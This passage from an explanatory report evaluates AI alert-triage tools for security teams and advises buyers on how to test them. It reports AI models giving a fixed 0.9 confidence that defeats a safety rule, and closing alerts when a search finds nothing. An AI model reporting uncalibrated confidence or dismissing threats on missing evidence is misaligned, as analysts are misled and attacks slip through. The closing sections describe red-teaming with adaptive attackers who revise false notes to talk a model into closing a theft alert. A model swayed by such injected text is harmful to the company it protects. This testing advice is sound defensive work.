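The Qwen models always output a confidence of 0.9, so the confidence rule never stopped them from closing an alert. A policy is more reliable if it depends on facts from outside the model, such as the size and destination of the copy.

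The result for Gemini 4 did not hold when Canale tested the pipeline, with its settings fixed, on three newly generated simulated periods. The pipeline kept 57% of the attacks in those periods, down from 61%, and the model lost four.

Unfamiliar types of attack were a much bigger problem. Canale wrote ten new attack types after tuning the detection rules. In the first three periods, the pipeline caught 113 of 128 attacks of the older types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the new types (17%). The detection stages missed the other 67 before anything reached the model, so no rule about closing alerts could have caught them.

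Results were even worse on real data. Canale ran several of the detection methods on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included activity by a team of authorised attackers. With a limit of 100 false positives a day, they detected that activity only once. The records came from a single source and had no identity tables, so the methods had little data to connect.

The pipeline also makes more work for analysts. Because it spreads risk to linked people and devices, analysts open an average of 4.3 case files for each detected attack, compared with 2.2 without the spreading. The simulated company had about 49 attacks a day for 200 employees, so most of the files contained a real attack. In a real company, nearly all would be false alarms. The delay and fees are minor by comparison, at about seven seconds per alert and two dollars per two-day period.

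### Actions that someone can undo

A wrong verdict does less harm if it leads only to a temporary action. In the earlier example, cutting off the database server was worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was above 33%. Suppose the tool can instead pause this one transfer for half an hour, which does 5 units of harm instead of 500. A missed attack still does 1,000 units of harm, so the threshold falls to 5/1,005, or about 0.5%.

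This assumes that an analyst looks up the ticket before the pause ends. If nobody does, the company must either let the transfer continue, which may complete the theft, or keep blocking it, which may stop a genuine migration. The company also has to pause the transfer early, because it can't recall data that has already left.

Anyone can in principle reopen a closed alert, but they need a reason to do so. A SOC could keep closed alerts for a few days and reopen them automatically if a related alert appeared. This would add little work, but it wouldn't help with an attack that raised only one alert.

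Canale compared automatic containment with a person reviewing every alert:

| | Automatic containment | Person reviews every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to containment | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 6 | 76 |

Automatic containment was about 20 minutes faster and needed far fewer reviews, but it contained only about half as many attacks. Two of its 16 actions a day also affected harmless activity. Canale recommends it only when confidence is high and a mistake would have little effect.

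The NCSC has outlined a method for rating the risk of defensive actions so that organisations can automate the safest ones, which often only advise a person, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Dave Chismon, the centre's CTO for architecture, warned that researchers still need ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. For instance, pausing a transfer might seem harmless but could interrupt a payment system that nobody knew depended on it.

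### How a buyer should test a tool

A buyer should first count the attacks the tool wrongly dismissed, as well as the alerts it closed. This requires simulated attacks whose events the testers can identify. The buyer should separately count the attacks that never raised an alert, and compare both counts with the number of false alarms per day, at settings the vendor fixed before the test.

Tests should also require the tool to find its own evidence. Some benchmarks give the model a selected file to analyse, which would hide a tendency Tsegai and colleagues found: closing an alert when a search returns nothing.

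Small tests can miss serious weaknesses. If a tool resists all 25 attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 attacks without a failure. The buyer should also repeat the test, because Canale found that Gemini 4's answers could vary even at the setting meant to minimise variation.

The test needs an adaptive attacker, who sees each verdict and can revise the text a set number of times. Nasr and colleagues recommend using human attackers as well as automated attacks, and telling the human attackers how the defence works. They also checked successful attacks by hand, because models that score the results can make mistakes. If a vendor says its tool resisted thousands of injections, the buyer should ask how many different techniques those injections used.

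Someone other than the vendor should supply the unseen attack types, and the vendor should not learn what they are until the test is over. The buyer should report the results for these types separately, because an overall rate can hide poor detection of new attacks. In Canale's first three periods, the overall detection rate was 61%, but it was 88% for familiar types and 17% for new ones.

A company without the staff for such a test can hire specialists. CREST, a non-profit body for the security industry, has introduced a standard and accreditation for firms that test AI systems, according to Professional Security. The accreditation covers the testing firm's methods and skills, so the buyer still has to specify what the firm should measure.

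For the night-time database copy, the testers could run the same theft with no note, with a fixed false explanation, and with one that an attacker revises after each verdict. They should also run genuine migrations with and without a note. If the tool closes the alert on the theft when there is no note, it has a problem unrelated to deception. If it closes the alert only after several revisions, the buyer knows roughly how much effort an attacker would need. If it escalates every genuine migration, it resists the false explanation but saves the analysts no work.
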